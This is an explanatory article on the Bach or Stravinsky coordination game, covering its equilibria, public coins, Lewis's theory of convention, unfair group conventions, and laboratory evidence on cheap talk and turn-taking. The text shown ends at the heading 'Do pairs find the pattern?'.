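# The Bach or Stravinsky Game: Choosing a Convention Once and Learning One by Trial and Error

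## What is the Bach or Stravinsky game, and how should it be played once?

In the Bach or Stravinsky game, two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. They choose at the same time, without talking, and each would rather hear the other's favourite together than their own alone. Game theorists use the game as a standard model of how people settle on a convention when they agree that they need one but disagree about which would be best.

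Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, introduced the game as the "battle of the sexes", with a man who prefers a prize fight and a woman who prefers a ballet, "following the usual cultural stereotype". Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025), in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*, recount that the economists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein replaced the fight and the ballet with Bach and Stravinsky concerts in their 1994 textbook *A Course in Game Theory*. Both names shorten to BoS. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, gives two examples that don't involve an evening out. In one, two merging firms need a common computer system, but each would like to keep its own. In the other, two party officials disagree about the best stand on an issue, but do worst if they take different stands and leave voters confused.

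### The payoff table

Luce and Raiffa gave each player 2 if both chose that player's favourite, 1 if both chose the other's favourite, and -1 if they went separately. Adding one to every payoff removes the negative numbers without changing any choice, since both sides of any comparison rise by the same amount.

| | Stravinsky fan goes to Bach | Stravinsky fan goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan goes to Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
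| Bach fan goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the Bach fan's payoff and the second is the Stravinsky fan's.

An *action* is something a player can do, here going to Bach or going to Stravinsky. A *strategy* is a player's plan for choosing an action. A player with a pure strategy chooses one action for certain, while a player with a mixed strategy gives each action a probability and uses a private random device, such as a spinner, to choose. A *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Both matching cells of the table are Pareto optimal, but the two mismatches are not, because either match would be better for both players.

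In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each thing it may observe. When the players choose once and see nothing beforehand, a player's policy is a single number, the probability of going to Bach. *Reinforcement learning* is a way to learn a policy by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

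### Two pure equilibria and a mixed one

The game has two pure equilibria, one where both players go to Bach and one where both go to Stravinsky. When both are at Bach, switching alone would reduce the Bach fan's payoff from 3 to 0 and the Stravinsky fan's from 2 to 0, so neither switches. The same reasoning applies when both are at Stravinsky, with the roles reversed. If they go to different concerts, either player would gain by joining the other, so neither mismatch is an equilibrium.

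This much depends only on the order in which the players rank the outcomes. A Bach fan presumably enjoys Bach a little even alone, but the table gives 0 for attending either event alone. Luzzati and colleagues account for this by splitting each payoff into the value of company and the player's *taste*, meaning what a player gets from each option regardless of what the other does. Let company be worth 5, the favourite event 4 and the other event 0. A match then gives 9 to one player and 5 to the other, going alone to one's favourite gives 4, and the two pure equilibria remain.

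If the value of company drops to 3, however, this is no longer a Bach or Stravinsky game. Joining the other player is now worth 3 and going alone to one's own favourite is worth 4, so each player does the latter whatever the other does. If only one player values company above taste, the single equilibrium has both at the favourite of the player who does not. Luzzati and colleagues also add a compromise, a film that each player values at 2. With company back at 5, seeing the film together gives each player 7 and becomes a third pure equilibrium. The two-option game has no such compromise, and the closest substitute, if the players cannot communicate, is to randomise.

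To find the mixed equilibrium, write *a* for the payoff from matching on one's favourite and *b* for the payoff from matching on the other's, with *a* greater than *b* and *b* greater than 0. Suppose the Stravinsky fan goes to Stravinsky with probability *q*. The Bach fan then expects *a*(1 − *q*) from going to Bach and *bq* from going to Stravinsky. If one of these is larger, the Bach fan should simply take it. Randomising makes sense only when they are equal:

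*a*(1 − *q*) = *bq*, which gives *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The same sum from the other side shows that the Bach fan must go to Bach with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) too. Each player therefore picks the favourite with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the rest follows:

- They meet at Bach with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*), and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they match with probability 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)².
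- Either action pays a player the same on average, so it is enough to work out one. Going to the other's favourite pays *b* whenever the other is there, which happens with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each player expects *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

With payoffs of 3 and 2, each player picks their favourite 3/5 of the time, they match 12/25 of the time, and each expects 6/5. Each would do better under a settled arrangement to always meet at the other's favourite, where they would get 2. This holds for other payoffs too, because the expected payoff is *b*, the payoff from meeting at the other's favourite, multiplied by a fraction below one. The chance of matching is always below one half, and it shrinks as the players care more about getting their favourite. With payoffs of 10 and 1, it is about 17 per cent.

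The probabilities in the mixed equilibrium can be interpreted without assuming that players choose a concert at random. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, also treats them as shares of a population, in which 3/5 of Bach fans always go to Bach, the rest always go to Stravinsky, and random pairing produces the same odds. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, allow another interpretation, in which the probabilities describe how unsure each player is about the other. The expected payoff is 6/5 under all of these interpretations.

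### What a public coin adds

Suppose both players watch a fair coin toss before they choose. If it lands heads, both go to Bach, and if it lands tails, both go to Stravinsky. They always match, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin. After heads, for example, a Stravinsky fan who expects the other player to go to Bach gets 2 for going to Bach and 0 for going to Stravinsky.

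Luce and Raiffa described this public coin in 1957 and remarked that players who cannot communicate cannot reach its payoffs. A match pays the two players 5 in total and a mismatch pays nothing, so they can average 2.5 each only if they match every time. Players who choose independently match every time only if neither randomises, and then one gets 3 and the other gets 2. If each player tosses a private coin instead, they match half the time and average 1.25 each. This is also unstable, because a player whose partner is tossing a private coin can average 1.5 by always choosing their own favourite.

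Tossing a coin that both players can see is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, an arrangement in which players condition their choices on a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. The game theorist Robert Aumann formalised the idea in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a version in which a combination of actions is drawn at random and each player receives their own part of it as a suggestion. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by departing from their suggestion while the others follow theirs. The suggestions may be private, but in Bach or Stravinsky this brings no benefit, because the public coin already gives the players the maximum combined payoff of 5. A biased coin works as well as a fair one, though the bias determines who does better. If the coin lands heads with probability *h*, the Bach fan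 expects 2 + *h* and the Stravinsky fan 3 − *h*.

A coin that both players can see helps them coordinate only if both expect it to govern the choice and read it the same way, with heads meaning Bach for both. If the Bach fan expects the other player to go to Stravinsky whatever the coin shows, the Bach fan does best to ignore the coin and go to Stravinsky too. So every equilibrium of the game without a coin is still an equilibrium of the game with one. The coin makes a fair arrangement available, but something else has to explain why the players settle on it.

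Players who can talk can simulate the coin toss themselves. Luzzati and colleagues describe a method from the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. Each player says "odd" or "even" at the same time, and they go to one concert if the words match and to the other if they differ. Either player can make the result fair by picking a word at random, whatever the other does. But Luzzati and colleagues think the players would very likely skip this method and each argue for their own favourite.

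### How it differs from its neighbours

In a *pure coordination game*, players need to match but do not care which option they match on. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep left or both keep right. They may still fail to match, but neither has a reason to resist a suggested agreement. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Introduction to Game Theory*, compare Bach or Stravinsky with another game in which the players' interests align, where matching on one option pays both players 2 and matching on the other pays both 1. Matching on the worse option is also an equilibrium, but both players have the same obvious reason to aim for the better one.

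The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the two other famous games of this size, involve real conflict. Giving the actions common names makes all three games easier to compare. In Bach or Stravinsky, *insisting* means going to one's own favourite and *giving way* means going to the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each inform on the other (insist) or keep quiet (give way). In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can drive on (insist) or swerve (give way). The payoffs below are Osborne's for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Aumann's for Chicken. Where only one player insists, that player's payoff comes first.

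| Game | Both insist | One insists, one gives way | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | 7, 2 | 6, 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing pays more whatever the other suspect does (3 against 2 if the other keeps quiet, 1 against 0 if the other informs), so neither suspect needs to predict the other's choice. The only equilibrium is for both to inform, which leaves both worse off than if both had kept quiet. Aumann shows that a coin flip cannot help, because a suspect whom the coin directs to keep quiet still does better by informing. In Bach or Stravinsky, the difficulty is reaching an agreement, not keeping it, because once the players agree to match, neither gains by breaking the agreement alone.

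Chicken looks much closer to Bach or Stravinsky. It also has two pure equilibria. In each, one player insists and the other gives way, and both players want to be the one who insists. The last column shows how the games differ. If two drivers both swerve, they get 6 each. If two music lovers both give way, each sits alone listening to the other's favourite composer. Giving way is therefore safe in Chicken, but no choice is safe in Bach or Stravinsky, because either one can leave the players at different concerts.

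### Why reasoning does not settle it

Suppose a player faces this choice once, with no coin and no history, and the other player will go to the first player's favourite concert with probability *r*. Going to the favourite has an expected payoff of 3*r*, and going to the other concert has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *r*), so the favourite is the better choice whenever *r* is above 2/5. This rule is sound but hard to apply, because the player must first estimate *r*.

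A player with no idea what the other will do might put *r* at one half and go to their favourite. But if both players reason like this, they both get 0. A player who anticipates this might give way and settle for 2, but the other player can reason the same way. Luce and Raiffa work through this reasoning and find that it can't settle the choice. The game is symmetric, so any argument one player finds for insisting or giving way is equally available to the other.

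A cautious player goes to the favourite with probability 2/5 and to the other concert with probability 3/5, which guarantees an average of 6/5 whatever the other player does. The mixed equilibrium has the same expected payoff but does not guarantee it. However, a player who expects a cautious partner should abandon caution, because going straight to the favourite then gives 9/5 on average. If both players do this, they both get 0 again.

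Suppose a theory of rational play must give both players the same advice, phrased in terms of "your favourite" and "the other's favourite". It cannot recommend either pure equilibrium, because each needs one player to insist on their favourite and the other to give way. The only equilibrium that treats the players alike is the mixed one, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. Pareto optimality does not help them choose between the pure equilibria, since both are Pareto optimal.

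Aumann raises a more general doubt. I play my part in an equilibrium only if I believe that you will play yours, and you play yours only if you believe the same of me. He concedes that to many readers this will sound like "a plain old circular argument". The usual reply is that equilibrium describes habit. Osborne assumes that players have long experience of the game against changing partners and have learned from it what to expect. Under that assumption, both pure equilibria make sense as settled social norms, though which one a society has depends on its past. *Bach or Stravinsky?* (Osborne 2006), an essay for a music festival, concludes that the two friends will both hear Bach or both hear Stravinsky, but that we can't tell which. Even that conclusion is too strong for two strangers who meet once, because they have no common experience to draw on. Unless something outside the payoff table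 makes one concert stand out, the theory doesn't rule out their going to different concerts.

### Moving first

The puzzle disappears if one player chooses first and the other sees the choice. Suppose the Bach fan goes first. If the Bach fan chooses Bach, the Stravinsky fan gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing, and so follows. The Bach fan can work this out in advance, so chooses Bach and gets 3. If the Stravinsky fan goes first, both hear Stravinsky. Each player would rather go first, since the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2, but even the second player does better than the 6/5 each expects in the mixed equilibrium.

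A player can also get the advantage of moving first by committing to a choice, even when the game has no official order of play. Luce and Raiffa imagine the man announcing that he is going to the fight and that no argument will change his mind, or producing a ticket he has already bought. If she believes him, her best reply is to go to the fight too. A player therefore benefits from disclosing a plan early and from having a reputation for stubbornness. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, disclosing a plan never helps, and the opponent may be able to exploit it.

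The commitment also needs less enforcement to be credible than most threats do. Osborne describes a supermarket that wants to deter a rival by threatening a price war. Once the rival has opened its store, a price war would hurt the supermarket too, so the rival has good reason to doubt the threat. But if a Bach fan says "I will be at Bach" and the other player believes it, the Bach fan will want to go there anyway.

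Buying a ticket first to force the choice can fail in two ways. Both players may buy tickets to different concerts before hearing from each other, causing the mismatch that each purchase was meant to prevent. The race to commit therefore has the same structure as the original game. Luce and Raiffa also warn that the person presented with a ticket may resent it enough to change the payoffs. If that person would now rather stay at home than give in to a bully, the table no longer describes the game, and the buyer spends the evening alone.

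## In what sense is a solution to the game a convention?

Two strangers who both guess right and meet at Bach have reached an equilibrium, but it would be odd to call that a convention. A couple who go to Bach every week because each expects the other to be there do seem to have one. The philosopher David Lewis tried to define the difference precisely in *Convention* (1969). He was replying to W. V. Quine and Morton White, who doubted that language rests on convention. If a convention is an agreement, the first speakers could not have made one without already having a language.

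Lewis looked for an account of convention that does not require prior agreement, and he found the beginnings of one in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume describes two men who row a boat together "by an agreement or convention, though they have never given promises to each other". The boat moves smoothly only if they keep the same rhythm. Which rhythm they keep matters little, so each man matches the stroke he expects from the other.

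### From a coordination problem to a convention

Lewis calls a combination of actions a *coordination equilibrium* if no player would have been better off had any one player, themselves or another, acted differently. (Nash equilibrium requires only that no player would have been better off changing their own action.) He calls a situation a *coordination problem* if the players' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two coordination equilibria from which any player who departed alone would lose.

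When such a problem recurs, past success can solve it. Suppose two people who need to meet find each other at a café by luck. Next time, each has some reason to think that the other will try the café again, so both go there, and this gives them a better reason the time after. That is roughly what Lewis means by a convention. His full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Convention* (2007) quotes, applies to a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. It has five conditions:

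- Everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
- Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

All this must also be *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone", so a rule about which side of the road to drive on is still a convention if a few drivers break it.

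A convention may start through luck or explicit agreement, but Lewis also drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out from the rest. Schelling asked people to choose a time and place to meet a friend in New York without communicating, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out that these people were Yale students, whose train into the city would normally have stopped there. What stands out therefore depends on people's shared experience. A focal point need not be the best option, and Lewis notes that it could even be uniquely bad, as long as the players notice it and expect each other to notice it.

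### Does Bach or Stravinsky qualify?

The couple who always go to Bach, with the same payoffs as before (3, 2 and 0), have a convention by Lewis's definition. Each goes to Bach and expects the other to. Each also wants the other to come, because both would get 0 if either stayed away. A habit of going to Stravinsky would have worked in the same way. Two people are enough for a convention, since Lewis counts even the rhythm that two rowers keep up for a few minutes.

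The mixed equilibrium does not qualify as a convention because it is a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium. The Bach fan expects 6/5 in it, but would expect 9/5 if the other player went to Bach.

The condition about similar preferences is harder to meet, because the players rank the two matches in opposite orders. Lewis requires only that the differences between the players' payoffs within a cell be small compared with some of the differences between cells. One of his examples is close to Bach or Stravinsky with a compromise added. Two people can meet at any of three places, and each gets 1.5 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's and 1.2 from meeting at the third. The largest difference within a cell is 0.5 and the largest between cells is 1.5, and Lewis accepts this as a coordination problem. The differences in the concert table are 1 and 3, which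 is the same ratio, so that game should meet the condition too. Lewis gives no cut-off, but with payoffs of 10 and 1 the differences are 9 and 10, and it is hard to maintain that the players' interests mostly coincide.

Lewis does not require people to be indifferent between the possible conventions, though Quine's foreword to the book calls "a certain indifference" the keynote of conventionality, as with a red light that might just as well have meant "go". Lewis writes that rival equilibria need be "only good enough so that everyone is ready to do his part", and he discusses a man who prefers the language of his fathers to the language of their conquerors. If his neighbours all speak the conquerors' language, the man will speak it too, and he is following a convention that he would gladly exchange for another. A Stravinsky fan who goes to the Bach concert every Friday is also following such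 a convention.

The conflict changes how sure the players must be of each other before they join in. Lewis measures how hard an equilibrium is to reach by how strongly each player must expect the other to do their part. In a pure coordination game with two equally good options, each player must be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will choose an option before choosing it too. To go to Bach, the Bach fan need only be more than 40 per cent sure that the other will be there, but the Stravinsky fan, who gains less from meeting there, must be more than 60 per cent sure. With payoffs of 10 and 1, these figures become about 9 and 91 per cent.

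Köster and colleagues call this *conflictual coordination*, where some possible conventions favour one party over another but everyone would rather have any of them than none. They take the term from Vanderschraaf and Richards's *Joint beliefs in conflictual coordination games* (1997), which applies it to crisis bargaining and the provision of public goods. Vanderschraaf and Richards find that when these games have more than two players, a player's belief that the others' choices are connected makes coordination less likely.

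### Conventions and norms

*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri 2006) distinguishes conventions from *social norms*. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and do better by matching them. Bicchieri illustrates this with a Bach or Stravinsky game in which golf and opera replace the concerts. On this account, a Stravinsky fan who keeps going to Bach because the other player does is acting in their own interest. Social norms apply in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can gain by breaking the rule while others keep it. Expecting others to comply is not enough there, so a norm also rests on normative expectations, meaning that people believe others think they ought to comply. They may also face gossip or ostracism if they don't. Hand signals on a stock exchange floor are a convention, so a trader who fails to use them misses a deal but isn't condemned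 for it.

The Stravinsky fan, then, does not need anyone's disapproval to keep going to Bach, since staying away would cost them 2.

Whether a rule is a norm depends on how people regard it. Bicchieri points out that an informal dress code is optional for office workers on a Friday, while a street gang may punish a member who ignores its own. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who departs from one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a convention is a principle people have jointly accepted, so that they think of themselves as "we" and hold one another to it. She argues that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when few people still send them.

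On Gilbert's view, a Bach fan whose partner doesn't come to the concert can complain of being wronged, as well as of being left alone. Lewis's conditions don't settle whether the partner has done anything wrong. Gilbert later conceded that Lewis's analysis may fit some social phenomena and hers others. That seems reasonable for concert-goers, since some couples would feel betrayed and others would only be annoyed.

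### How an arbitrary difference decides who gives way

Reasoning from the payoff table cannot tell one player to insist and the other to give way, but a visible difference between them can.

In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back. Lewis assumed that people didn't much mind whether they rang back or waited. But if each person would rather the other paid for the call, this is the Bach or Stravinsky game, where waiting means insisting on your preferred outcome and ringing back means giving way.

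The biologist John Maynard Smith called this kind of difference an *uncorrelated asymmetry*. It distinguishes the players but has no effect on what they stand to win or how well they could fight for it. The rule "the original caller rings back" is the same for everyone, but under it the two people act differently. The opposite rule would also work. At the concert hall, the rule might be that whoever arrived first chooses.

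Suppose that waiting while the other person rings has a payoff of 3, and ringing while the other waits has a payoff of 2. Under Oberlin's rule, someone who originates half of their calls averages 2.5, the same as if a fair public coin decided who rings. The rule is a correlated equilibrium in which the shared signal is who called whom.

The economist Robert Sugden explains property in a similar way. When two people want the same thing, the one who already has it stands firm and the other backs off. This is a rule for Chicken, and it fails Lewis's fourth condition. A driver who swerves would rather the other driver swerved too, for a payoff of 6 instead of 2, so he does not want the other to keep to the rule. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who gives way wants the other to insist, because otherwise they go to different concerts. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf drop the fourth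 condition so that rules of possession count as conventions.

### When the difference is a group label

Oberlin's rule is fair to people who make about as many calls as they receive. Under a different rule, the woman rings back whenever the line drops between a man and a woman, so men get 3 from each of these calls and women get 2. Women still have good reason to follow this rule, because a woman who waits instead gets 0, and 2 is more than the 6/5 they would expect from the mixed equilibrium. The game's old name, the Battle of the Sexes, fits this case rather well, and Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, connects it with the historical struggle between women and men.

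*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys models in which rules like this arise without anyone designing them. The agents meet repeatedly, tend to repeat or copy whatever has worked well, and can see which group a partner belongs to. In a *complementary coordination game*, two people succeed only by taking different actions. If one action is better than the other, one group can end up with the worse one permanently. O'Connor's example is a division of labour in which men do paid work and women do housework. This can happen even if the groups have equal ability and start from equal positions, as long as people recognise the categories, act on them and learn to do what benefits themselves.

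A fair convention is more likely when the players can split the payoff equally. Much of the work O'Connor surveys uses a bargaining game in which two people each demand 3, 5 or 7 out of 10, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A single population usually settles on 5 each, the only demand that uses up the whole 10 when everyone makes it. In one early model, two labelled groups also reached 5 each most often, but they sometimes settled on 7 for one group and 3 for the other. Bach or Stravinsky has no outcome like 5 each, so if two groups with different tastes settle on one concert, only one of them gets its favourite.

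Chance may decide which group that is, but some differences between the groups shift the odds. O'Connor and Justin Bruner found that the group with the better fallback, if bargaining fails, tends to end up with more. In the concert game, a better fallback makes insisting less risky. If the Bach fan gets 1 from a mismatch instead of 0, they should insist whenever they are more than 33 per cent sure that the other will give way, down from 40 per cent. Group size also matters, because members of a small group meet outsiders more often and so learn sooner how to deal with them. If accommodating is the safer choice, the small group learns to accommodate and the large group then learns to take advantage. The small group can gain instead when bold demands yield more on average.

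The advantage lasts only if people cannot easily change groups. In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues examine the usual assumption that labels are fixed and easy to see. When agents can change labels, those getting less switch labels, and the unfair conventions disappear. When labels are hard to read, unfair conventions arise less often. But where labels are fixed and clear, nobody can end an unfair convention alone. O'Connor therefore doubts that moral education or anti-bias training will do much unless many people also start to demand more.

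### Does a convention need common knowledge?

Lewis's definition requires each member of the couple at Bach to know that the other expects them, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Lewis thought that people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth level. He argued that the levels are separate reasons for the same action, so people can act on the first few and ignore the rest. This explains how they manage without long chains of reasoning, but makes it less clear why the definition should require them. Sugden and Robin Cubitt argue that Lewis meant something quite different from the endless hierarchy that later theorists formalised, though other scholars think the difference is small.

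The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a counterexample in which the members of an isolated society believe, on religious grounds, that their language is the only possible one. They do not know that any alternative exists, let alone have common knowledge of one, yet their language seems as conventional as any other.

The concert game requires much less. To choose Bach, the Stravinsky fan only has to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will be there, and it makes no difference whether the Bach fan knows this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Hume's requirement was closer to this, because he held that people must all know what behaviour to expect from one another. Expectations about expectations matter more when people have no history to rely on, as with Schelling's students, who had to guess what others would find obvious.

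### Can a convention be a habit?

Most people who follow a convention have never worked out why they should. Ruth Millikan, another critic of Lewis, defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, whether from conformism, lack of imagination or a wish to play safe. On her account, people can follow a convention without reasoning about it.

Experiments with animals lend this some support. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, describe earlier experiments in which pairs of baboons saw two coloured squares and got a reward if both chose the same colour. The whole group came to share a ranking of seven colours, which let pairs match more often than chance. Mohan and Biro gave the same task to 40 pairs of people. They expected pairs with more information to form conventions faster, but the extra information delayed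 the conventions. This counts against the idea that conventions depend on explicit reasoning. The experiments are weaker evidence about conflictual coordination, because neither the baboons nor the people earned more from one colour than from another.

Bicchieri replies that automatic behaviour can still rest on beliefs and preferences, which people notice only when something upsets them. One way to tell whether a habit is also a convention is to ask what someone would do if everyone else stopped. People would go on brushing their teeth, so that is merely a shared habit. A Stravinsky fan may have gone to Bach concerts for years without thinking about it. If they would stop once the Bach fan stopped coming, the habit is also a convention. If they would keep going alone, they have probably come to like Bach.

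### Where is the population?

The game's payoff table describes only two players, but drivers rely on people they have never met. Lewis explained this reliance as generalizing from a sample. Someone who has seen many Americans drive on the right expects the next driver to do the same, and expects that driver to have seen much the same thing. This explains how a convention survives, but not how a whole population comes to have one. Gilbert objected that focal points cannot explain that either, because an option's standing out gives me no reason to choose it unless I already expect you to choose it.

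Sugden, Brian Skyrms and Peyton Young responded by modelling the population directly. Sugden treats conventions as strategies that, once established, persist even when a few people try something else. In Skyrms's models, strategies with above-average payoffs spread, and conventions can emerge without a focal point. Which one emerges depends on how people happened to behave at the start. Young's agents respond to what others have done before but occasionally choose at random. In the concert game, suppose more than 60 per cent of Bach fans and more than 40 per cent of Stravinsky fans already go to Bach. Going to Bach then has the higher payoff for both groups, so both have reason to move further towards it.

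Sugden thinks that people who learn from experience still need salience, because they must agree on what to infer from the past. Lewis had noticed this difficulty in the case of a dropped telephone call. If I rang you yesterday, the line dropped and I rang back, there is a precedent, but it could mean either that I ring back or that the original caller does. These rules conflict if you ring me today and the line drops again. Similarly, after one evening together at Bach, the Bach fan may conclude that they always go to Bach, while the Stravinsky fan may conclude that they take turns and that Stravinsky is next. Both conclusions fit what happened that evening, and each player has a motive to prefer their own.

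## What do people do when they play it once, and again and again?

Strangers who play Bach or Stravinsky in a laboratory, with no coin and no way to talk, choose different concerts more often than not. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested how much it would help to let players communicate briefly beforehand. In one version, the players could not communicate. In another, one player told the other which action they planned to take. In the other two, both players announced their plans simultaneously, either once or in three successive rounds. Economists call such announcements *cheap talk* because they are free and not binding.

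People need some practice to understand a game, but practice with the same partner would turn a single choice into a relationship. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes the usual way round this. Participants play many times, each time with a different anonymous partner, and their earnings depend on their payoffs. Crawford gives these rates of matching, from three papers by the same team:

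| Messages before play | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

### Without messages

If each player independently insists with probability *s*, they match with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). This is never more than one half, so 41 per cent isn't far below the best such players could manage. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, reports that people new to games of this kind come fairly close to the mixed equilibrium as a group, and earn slightly more than the equilibrium payoff. Daniel Kahneman said of such results that to a psychologist "it looks like magic", since hardly anyone works out *a*/(*a* + *b*) before choosing.

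Crawford explains this by proposing that people reason only a step or two ahead, and that some go further than others. In the concert game, players who take one step assume their partner is equally likely to choose either concert, so they insist on their own favourite. Players who take two steps anticipate this and give way. If 60 per cent of players take one step and 40 per cent take two, the population looks like the mixed equilibrium, although nobody randomises. If the split is even, they match 50 per cent of the time instead of 48. This accounts for the "magic" without any difficult calculation. But the shares vary between settings and researchers estimate them from people's choices, so the theory explains a rate of matching better than it predicts one.

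### Why one message works better than two

If only one player can speak, naming a concert gives that player the advantage of moving first, even without buying a ticket. In the experiments, pairs with one-way messages almost always coordinated on the sender's preferred outcome.

Letting only one player speak also gives the players different roles, which the payoff table does not. When both speak at once, each can name their own favourite, and they still have no agreement. Crawford explains the modest effect of two-way messages with a model by the economist Joseph Farrell. In this model, players act on the first pair of announcements that name the same concert and ignore any that conflict. If they run out of rounds without a match, they play the mixed equilibrium.

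With payoffs of 3 and 2 and one round of messages, each player in Farrell's model announces their own favourite with probability 9/13, or about 69 per cent. They insist on their favourite more often in messages than in actions, because they can still expect a payoff of 6/5 if their messages disagree but get 0 if their actions do. Their messages agree 43 per cent of the time, and chance matches after a disagreement bring the total rate of coordination to 70 per cent. Further rounds help less and less, because a player with more chances to settle later has less reason to give way now, and the rate never passes 80 per cent.

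In general, that ceiling is 2*b*/(*a* + *b*). With payoffs of 10 and 1 it is 18 per cent, barely above the 17 per cent the players would reach without talking. The more the players disagree, the less it helps them to talk at the same time. The exact predictions of Farrell's model depend on the payoffs, but Crawford judges that the experimental results come very close to them.

Two-way messages work better than one-way messages in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but each worries that the other will settle for a hare. Crawford reports that pairs coordinated on the stag 90 per cent of the time with two-way messages, 53 per cent with one-way messages and almost never without any. Hearing from both hunters helps because each needs reassurance from the other, whereas the concert-goers need one of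 them to give way.

In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) gave each player private information before a version of the game. As in earlier work, the players earned more when only one of them could send a message. About 80 per cent of messages about this information were truthful.

A difference between the players can help them coordinate even if neither speaks. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) gave one player the option of taking another payoff instead of playing. In theory, a player who turns down a good alternative signals that they intend to insist on their preferred outcome, since giving way would earn them less than the alternative. The researchers found only limited support for this theory. Part of the option's effect came from offering it to only one player, which gave the pair a focal point.

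Whether people follow a suggestion from outside seems to depend more on fairness. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, who publicly recommended one equilibrium of a different coordination game. Players coordinated 98 per cent of the time when the recommended equilibrium was efficient and treated them equally, compared with 40 per cent when there was no recommendation. When the recommended equilibrium was unfair, they coordinated only 16 per cent of the time. People who readily follow a partner's announcement to their own disadvantage may not accept the same outcome when a third party recommends it, though the two results come from different games.

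All these experiments restrict what people can say. A player who can only name an action can't propose a coin toss, offer to take turns or apologise for last time. Crawford thinks people who can use ordinary language probably solve such problems much more efficiently than Farrell's model implies.

### Taking turns

Two people who meet every week can go to Bach one week and Stravinsky the next. Each then averages 2.5 a round, the same as if they had followed a fair public coin. A one-shot policy is a single probability, but a player who alternates must remember what happened before and follow a rule such as "if we were both at Bach last time, go to Stravinsky".

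Luce and Raiffa guessed in 1957 that "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation". Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, show that this can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In their equilibrium, the players randomise until they first match. After that, each insists if the other insisted last time and gives way if the other gave way, so they alternate. If anyone breaks the pattern, both play the mixed equilibrium in every later round.

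A Stravinsky fan whose turn it is to go to Bach gets 2 now by going, then 3, 2, 3 and so on. Going to Stravinsky instead gives the fan 0 now and an average of 6/5 in every later round. A player whose turn it is to hear their favourite would lose even more by switching. Breaking the pattern is therefore a mistake however much or little the player cares about the future. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is more fragile, because informing on the other suspect brings an immediate gain that only a player who cares enough about later rounds will give up.

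Players also insist on their favourite less often than in the one-shot game, because whoever gives way first gets their favourite next time. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, then under Lau and Mui's formula each player insists about 53 per cent of the time until they match, compared with 60 per cent in a single game. The pair takes about two rounds on average to match. With longer turns, such as a month of Bach followed by a month of Stravinsky, it matters more who goes first, so players hold out for longer. Lau and Mui find that switching every round gives the highest payoffs of any such pattern.

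This does not prove that people will alternate, because meeting at Bach every week is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many more complicated patterns.

### Do pairs find the pattern?

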